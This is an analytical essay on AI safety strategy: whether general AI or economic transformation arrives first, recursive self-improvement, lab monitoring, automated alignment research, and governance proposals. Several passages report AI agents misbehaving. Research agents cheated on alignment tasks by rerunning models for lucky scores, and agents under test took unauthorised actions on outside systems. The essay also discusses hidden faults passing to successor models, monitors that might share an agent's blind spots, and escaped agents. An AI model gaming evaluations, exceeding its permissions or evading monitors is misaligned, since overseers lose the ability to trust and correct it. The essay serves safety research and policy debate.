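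Several harms can also combine into one that a society can't recover from, even if it could recover from each alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions can weaken a society until a single event causes a catastrophe. For example, a country with high unemployment, little trust in its government and damaged computer networks would cope badly with a pandemic. Dafoe makes a similar point using cancer as an example, where reducing smoking can do more good than paying for chemotherapy. Repairing institutions could likewise prevent catastrophes that begin elsewhere, including some caused by general AI.

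80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while for many other risks the number is "in the tens". Those counts probably leave out most people who work on ordinary cybersecurity or public health, so misuse may be less neglected than it appears. But few of those people work on stopping an AI-enabled coup or measuring whether a government still needs its citizens, so an extra researcher could make more difference on those problems.

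## What should safety work put first if general AI comes before transformation?

If general AI comes before transformation, safety work should first make sure that the agent does what its developers intend and that outsiders can find out how the developers are using it. At that point, a general agent exists, perhaps only inside two or three companies, while governments, employers and the public carry on as before. Hardly anyone has practice supervising such a system. Economic statistics are a poor warning sign, because a company can use thousands of copies for its own research without selling anything new.

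The agent probably wouldn't stay hidden for years. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI companies have strong incentives to get their systems adopted across the economy. But a company might use the agent internally for months before releasing it, and those months could matter a great deal if the agent is helping to build its successor.

### How one agent could lead to an intelligence explosion

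Suppose a laboratory trains an agent that can do most of its researchers' work, and sets 10,000 copies to look for better training methods. The copies find methods that produce a more capable agent on the same chips, and copies of the new agent find further improvements sooner. After several rounds, the laboratory could have a system far more capable than anything outsiders have seen, and its staff might no longer be able to check the agents' work. If an early agent had a hidden fault in its goals, it might pass that fault on to the agents it helped train.

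Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the end of this process, when an AI designs and develops its own successor without people. It says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Handing all the research to AI wouldn't guarantee an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when an acceleration becomes "self-sustaining", meaning that AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if outside inputs such as staff and chips don't grow. The process could fall short of this in several ways.

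AI progress can be limited by a shortage of chips for experiments rather than a shortage of ideas, and some better methods may pay off only in larger training runs. People can also be the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic as AI writes more of it. A company could remove that constraint by letting AI approve its own code, but it would lose a safety check.

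The easy improvements may also run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process that are easy to test, then stalls on the rest.

Each round also takes time. If training a new model takes three months, there can be only four rounds a year, however clever the agents are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. It also identifies a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't approach infinity by any fixed date, so a minimum time per round doesn't rule out dangerously fast progress.

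The agent might even object to building a successor. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI that can't align its successor has the same reason as people not to build one. This would offer protection only if the agent had its own goals and was free to refuse, since an obedient agent would build whatever its developers asked for.

Finally, AI might improve only at AI research and similar work, such as coding and mathematics. That would limit the explosion but also remove the economic warning. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress on research algorithms can accelerate while progress on the abilities most employers need does not, so economic output doesn't accelerate either.

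### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term measures how strongly one thing responds to another. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. The effect of algorithms on capability is estimated at 6.5, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more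 productive.

The best available estimate is that each extra point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. On these figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on. This feedback more than doubles the original gain before dying out.

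Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% a point, above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers write that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

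*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. Anyone watching for an intelligence explosion therefore has to measure how much improvements in AI contribute to further improvements, not just how fast AI is progressing.

### What the laboratories report

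Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At least 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

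To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then examined how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. That makes the index easy to repeat, but outsiders would need to regrade a sample before relying on it.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did its share instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would go about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

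OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar results. In its research organisation, the ratio of AI workdays to human workdays rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 in November. Yet people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* criticises Anthropic for not separating the gains due to self-improvement from those due to more chips, more data and human-led research.

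### Does a slow-moving world leave time to learn?

Narayanan and Kapoor give the main reason to worry less. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people decide how much power to give it, for example by letting it spend money, run experiments or direct staff. They also think regulation can strengthen businesses' existing reasons to avoid AI they can't oversee. If AI spreads slowly as a result, people should have time to find its faults while the damage is still small.

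The distinction is sound, and a world that AI hasn't transformed has some protection. People still staff the armies, power stations and banks, so an agent that escaped control would have fewer automated systems to take over. A few laboratories are also easier to inspect than a whole economy.

But agents already have considerable power in those laboratories. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. This work requires them to run code and use the company's computers. Agents under test also took unauthorised actions on outside systems in 2026, before any economic transformation, so the limits that developers set on an agent's power don't always hold.

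Learning from mistakes also requires somebody to notice them. Anthropic's software checks every action by these agents and blocks about one in 47,000. Its monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Fifty could be enough if the software selects the right ones, but it might never select transcripts that show a fault it shares with the agents.

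Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for mistakes that show up quickly. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls after the failures of 2026. The argument works less well for a subtle fault in an agent that helps train the next one, because several generations could pass before anyone saw the effects, and slow economic change doesn't slow research inside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement might be possible, and they want early-warning systems for it.

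### Aligning, inspecting and securing the agent

If general AI comes first, aligning the agent matters more than it would in a world of narrow tools, because a general agent might pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The danger could begin with internal use, but companies usually focus their safety checks on product releases. Developers would have to test each agent before using it in their own research, and keep testing it during training. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

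Nobody can yet prove that an agent is aligned, so outsiders need to check the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the risk that AI would substantially accelerate its research before fully automating it. A rule that takes effect only at full automation could therefore come too late.

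Outside evaluators would need access to the systems that a company uses internally, including those it never plans to sell. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Companies should also publish the figures that would show how strong the feedback is. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly. Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

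Security comes next, because theft could quickly spread a problem from a few laboratories to the rest of the world. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's monitoring or safeguards. Laboratories would have to limit access to the weights and watch for large transfers of data. They would also have to guard against the agents themselves, which work on the same computers. Outside evaluators can test a model through the company's own systems, without extra copies of the weights.

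### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI speeds up capabilities research, safety research will fall behind unless AI speeds it up too. Raj reports that during one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Within research driven by AI, safety's share was about 12%. Anthropic cautions that safety work often needs less computing power, so these figures don't measure how much effort it puts into safety.

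*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, using small open models that showed it. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the score before trying again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy a stronger model's answers, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each fault hidden.

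Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the leading methods improved results on all ten hidden benchmarks, and that the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, but the conditions favored the agents. Chen and colleagues collected 30 human ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 experienced researchers, who had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck helped them too. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

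The study has other limits. Its check for lost abilities could miss a drop of around 11 points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, though each drop was within the margin of error. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same model hoping for a lucky score, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. A more determined agent might hide its cheating better.

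A smaller experiment comes closer to the problem laboratories would face, where a weaker AI has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score.

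*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents are more dangerous on questions whose answers people can't easily check. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If ten reviewers each had a 10% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten missed it would be one in ten billion if their errors were independent, but could be one in ten if they shared a blind spot.

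Even reading the agents' work is hard. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

Laboratories should therefore give agents the measurable problems now and use the time saved to design better tests. An earlier Anthropic study also found that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Agents can help improve those evaluations, as *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests, but people would still have to decide whether a test measures what they care about.

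### The means to slow down

If testing reveals a serious fault, a laboratory must be able to stop long enough to fix it. OpenAI's experience shows why pausing work on one model may not be enough. In August 2026, it restricted work on Astra after finding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, its training experiments used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models but 17% more on other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. A plan for slowing down therefore has to cover what happens to the spare chips, for example by reserving them for safety research or customers.

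Rivals could also overtake a laboratory that stopped alone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic wants a system that would let several laboratories in different countries slow down together and confirm that the others had too. Governments would probably have to help, and agreement looks difficult. Ghaffary reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September 2026, while President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI's risks "a hoax".

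A pause would be easier to agree on before transformation than after it. While only a few laboratories depend on general agents, switching the agents off delays research and costs their owners money. Once hospitals, power grids and armies also depend on them, switching them off could itself be a disaster.

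## Can the order be chosen, and what should be done while it is unknown?

People could probably influence the order a little, but nobody has a reliable way to choose it. Governments could slow work on general agents, and funders could speed up useful tools, though both would face strong commercial pressure. While the order is unknown, most safety work should focus on measures that help in either order, and some should address dangers that arise in only one.

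### Three paths

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the fullest case for thinking about order. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), published that December, describes three hypothetical paths:

- Silent intelligence explosion: AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly. The world then suddenly faces superintelligent agents, which may be out of control.
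- Turbocharged economy: AI speeds up growth in many industries and research in every field, although research still needs people. Many workers lose their jobs and a few people become extremely rich. Society learns by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability, and an intelligence explosion begins only later.
- Epistemics first: AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background of platforms they already use, and increasingly determines what they see and trust.

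On the silent path, general agents arrive before transformation. The economic path is closer to the reverse order, though its agents might already count as AGI on some definitions. The third path might reach neither milestone for a while. Forethought compares the third path's later stages to literacy, computers and liberal democracy, and computers alone fall well short of Karnofsky's standard.

Forethought's main claim is that early changes affect who holds power, what people think about AI and what tools they have. A safety plan that is sensible on one path could therefore be useless on another. On the silent path, today's institutions will still be in charge when AGI arrives, so it makes sense to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to plan a coordinated slowdown. Most other preparation can wait, because superintelligent AI could help with it.

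On the economic path, AI will be a much bigger political issue by the time anyone can build AGI. Plans that need strong political support become more realistic, but governments may have fallen behind private companies or stopped serving their citizens. On the third path, people may be able to coordinate on a scale impossible now. Forethought would prepare ambitious agreements for that world and put less effort into plans that rely on how people make decisions now. It would also look for ways that AI assistants might mislead the people who depend on them.

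Forethought thinks people working now may have more influence over the early changes than the later ones, because they can predict the early changes better and nobody else will get the chance to shape them. Later problems will probably attract more people, and perhaps a huge amount of AI labour, though Forethought accepts that some of them still need an early start.

### Why not concentrate on AGI?

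Forethought doubts that AGI will come too fast for earlier changes to matter, because today's systems already seem close to powering important changes and technology rarely advances in large jumps. It also expects some uses to spread quickly. In footnotes to the newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, it notes that smartphones and navigation apps went from niche products to very widespread use in less than a decade. Some technologies don't need many users to matter. For example, a few journalists could pass an automated forecaster's predictions on to millions of readers.

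This answer is weaker than it looks. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus put general AI about six years away, so a technology that took nearly a decade to spread could arrive too late. Steady progress doesn't guarantee early effects either, because firms may take longer to reorganise than AI takes to become general. In 2026, AI did a growing share of the research at Anthropic while American productivity grew at an ordinary rate. That fits the silent path, though the early years of the economic path could look the same.

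The other reason to concentrate on AGI is that effort might matter most on the silent path, where the stakes would be extremely high and few other people would be paying attention. Forethought agrees that work there could have an outsized influence, but sees similar opportunities on the other paths. It also thinks people are often badly placed to help on the silent path, because the measures they propose tend to seem underwhelming, though it acknowledges in its footnotes that this is a subjective judgement. Since then, the experiments in which AI agents corrected known faults in other models have given some reason to think more can be done.

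Forethought doesn't put probabilities on the three paths or estimate how much good any measure would do on each. It tentatively expects changes in collective reasoning to be among the important early ones, and is more confident that the order matters. This difference in confidence seems right, since the argument for thinking about order holds even if the silent path is the most likely.

Forethought also suggests trying to change the order, because the silent path looks unusually dangerous. Suppose AGI is six years away and good tools for large-scale negotiation are nine years away. The two would arrive together if the tools came three years sooner or AGI came three years later. However, companies now build most such tools from general models, so money spent on the tools may also bring AGI closer. Forethought therefore prefers to speed up changes that contribute little to superintelligence.

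### Narrow AI only

*We don't need AGI for an amazing future* makes the simplest proposal for delaying AGI, which is to build powerful narrow AI but hold off on AGI until someone can prove that it is aligned. This would permit self-driving cars, automated factories and systems like AlphaFold. It would forbid any system, or group of systems, that combined awareness of its own strategic position with the ability to make and pursue plans. AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so the essay predicts that such a system wouldn't try to protect itself or gain power.

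The essay admits that an aligned superintelligence could do more than any network of narrow systems, and that building many specialised systems might cost more. It also accepts that narrow AI could help people make weapons or run a police state, and that interacting systems might together come to resemble an AGI.

Contrary to this plan, competition has already led companies to adapt general models to many jobs. The essay supports a moratorium on AGI and calls for regulation, but doesn't explain how to enforce the line between narrow and general systems.

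### Closing the gates to AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, offers a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He would permit what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three. A superhuman system for one field would qualify, as would a very capable general system that answers questions but doesn't act. Developers could also combine such systems, as long as people kept control of the whole.

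Aguirre would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ basic arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the speed of a running system to 10²⁰ FLOP a second. By Restrepo's range for the human brain, a system at the speed limit could still do as much arithmetic as 100 to 10,000 brains. Aguirre intends the caps mainly to stop superintelligence, and accepts that only a very low limit would be likely to prevent AGI.

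For AGI, he relies on liability and licences. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could escape this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Developers of the most capable systems would also need a licence before building them, with numerical guarantees of safety. Today's leading agents are general, skilled at many tasks and able to work for hours with little direction, so they might well need such guarantees.

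Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer under the plan, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and still enjoy nearly all its benefits, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent. This is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but it offers little to people who would die waiting for a cure.

Competition between companies needn't undo the caps, because only a few firms make the most advanced chips, and those chips could include hardware that enforces the rules. A chip might stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence, or be unable to connect to chips outside an approved group. Competition between countries is harder to control. Aguirre says the United States and China would each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, and he admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from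 developing technology they badly want.

The caps would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, after five years, 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what had taken nearly 10²⁹. Regulators would have to cut the cap about a hundredfold to keep it equally strict, and by then many more people could afford enough hardware to exceed it.

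### General intelligence without an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building general intelligence that is not an agent. The design, called Scientist AI, would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and would have no goals of its own. A good enough Scientist AI would be AGI on Google DeepMind's grid, but not under OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy.

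Three features should stop it from becoming an agent. Its training data would separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it learned to explain human lies and ambitions without imitating them. It would keep no memory between questions. Its training would never reward it for what happened after it answered. An AI rewarded for accurate long-term forecasts, for example, might try to make the world more predictable, but this one would get no reward for doing so.

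Bengio and his colleagues want to use it to propose theories and experiments for human scientists, to help those scientists work out whether safe superintelligence is possible, and to check other AI systems. To check an agent, it would estimate the chance that the agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version. In simplified form, their result is:

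chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

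Those two numbers are invented. Bengio and his colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fitted together, and that C is small because training does not reward the harm. Researchers still have to test these assumptions. LawZero is the nonprofit where Bengio leads this research, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the group's paper proposes experiments to test them. That paper sets requirements for sorting claims from facts in the training data but gives no complete method. Its argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent built on top of the predictor.

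Competition could undo the design through that last gap, because a developer could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. According to the 2025 paper, treaties could reduce the risk of hostile groups doing this but couldn't remove it. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio considers the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions.

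Scientist AI is therefore unlikely to replace agents. It has better prospects as a check on them, because companies that sell agents also want to avoid disasters. They would be more likely to use it if it were cheap and rarely blocked harmless actions.

### What do current rules look for?

The EU's AI Act starts with generality, covering models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. Models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. A model falls in this class if technical evaluations show "high impact capabilities", according to the July 2026 consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The European Commission can also add a model it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact. Training compute serves as a shortcut, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP according to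 INNOQ's *Article 51*.

American state laws focus more on the developer and the possible damage. California's frontier AI law, as signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues and defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage to property. Companies' own frameworks mostly deal with individual abilities. OpenAI, for example, has separate thresholds for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

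None of these rules waits for AGI or transformation. That is sensible, because people still disagree about whether AGI exists, and a transformation might be obvious only after the best time to act. But each rule can miss something:

- A specialised model that designs viruses isn't general and may need little computing. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would miss such a system, while a company threshold for biological weapons would catch it, if its developer had one.
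- A general agent that a laboratory uses only for its own research may largely escape the EU's rules until it goes on the market. A threshold for self-improvement would apply sooner, but the company would be judging itself.
- A cheap general model might replace millions of clerks and officials without any copy being dangerous. Thresholds for dangerous abilities might never apply, even if governments came to depend much less on their citizens. The Commission's power to consider a model's impact comes closest to covering this.

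### Which measures help in either order?

Suppose a specialised measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points if general AI came first, and do nothing otherwise. A broad measure that costs the same would cut it by 2 points in either order. The specialised measure is better only if general AI has more than a 40% chance of coming first (2 divided by 5). Someone who has little idea of the order should therefore usually prefer the broad measure, unless the specialised one is much more effective or badly neglected.

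| Measure | When it helps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits, including of systems used only inside companies | Either order | Auditors could find a secret loyalty in military software or a hidden fault in a research agent |
| Protecting model weights | Either order | A thief could misuse a specialised biology model or a general agent |
| Stronger cyber defences and screening of DNA orders | Either order | Attackers need a way in, or materials, whatever kind of AI helps them |
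| Limits on automated police and soldiers | Either order | They make a coup harder and leave an escaped agent less to take over |
| Tracking how much institutions still depend on people | Mainly transformation first | If AGI arrives in an otherwise ordinary economy, there is little change to measure at first |
| Testing an agent before it helps train its successor | Mainly general AI first | The agent could pass on a hidden fault |
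| A joint pause by the leading laboratories | Mainly general AI first | Stopping is easier before the economy depends on the agents |

Some measures help in one order but could do harm in the other. Sharing the best systems among several parties makes sense if the main danger is a coup backed by AI, but if it is a misaligned general agent, every extra copy gives the agent another chance to escape. *A Narrow Path*, another plan that Aguirre endorses, would instead put all frontier development under one international body. That could make a general agent easier to control, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled the body. Governments should be slower to adopt measures like these than audits or better security, and should make them easier to reverse.

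### Insurance that needs no forecast

Robin Hanson wants a rule that doesn't depend on his own forecasts or anyone else's. On Overcoming Bias, he proposes requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance of about $100 billion per event for the kinds of disaster their executives have said could happen soon. Governments might require more coverage as more dangerous situations approach.

Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the yearly premium would be:

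premium = yearly chance of the event × payout

If insurers thought a company had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, they would charge it $10 million a year, which a leading laboratory would barely notice. At one in 100 they would charge $1 billion, and at one in ten, $10 billion. Companies could carry on much as before unless insurers thought the risk was high, in which case the companies would have to slow down or stop.

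The rule could work whichever milestone comes first, because the insurer would owe the same amount whether a narrow tool or a general agent caused the damage. It would have to cover AI that companies use internally as well as AI they sell. Insurers would also have good reason to inspect a laboratory before insuring it for $100 billion.

However, insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI disasters on this scale. If insurers refused to offer cover at any price, the rule would become a ban. Because payouts would be limited, premiums would also be too low to reflect the worst risks. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, but an insurer that owed at most $100 billion would charge only $100 million. Insurers would have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make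 a claim.

Insurance would work better with strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes, under which victims wouldn't have to prove that a company was careless. Aguirre thinks liability can't replace regulation for risks this large, though. Neither liability nor insurance would do much about harm without a clear event or culprit, such as people gradually losing political influence because their work no longer matters.
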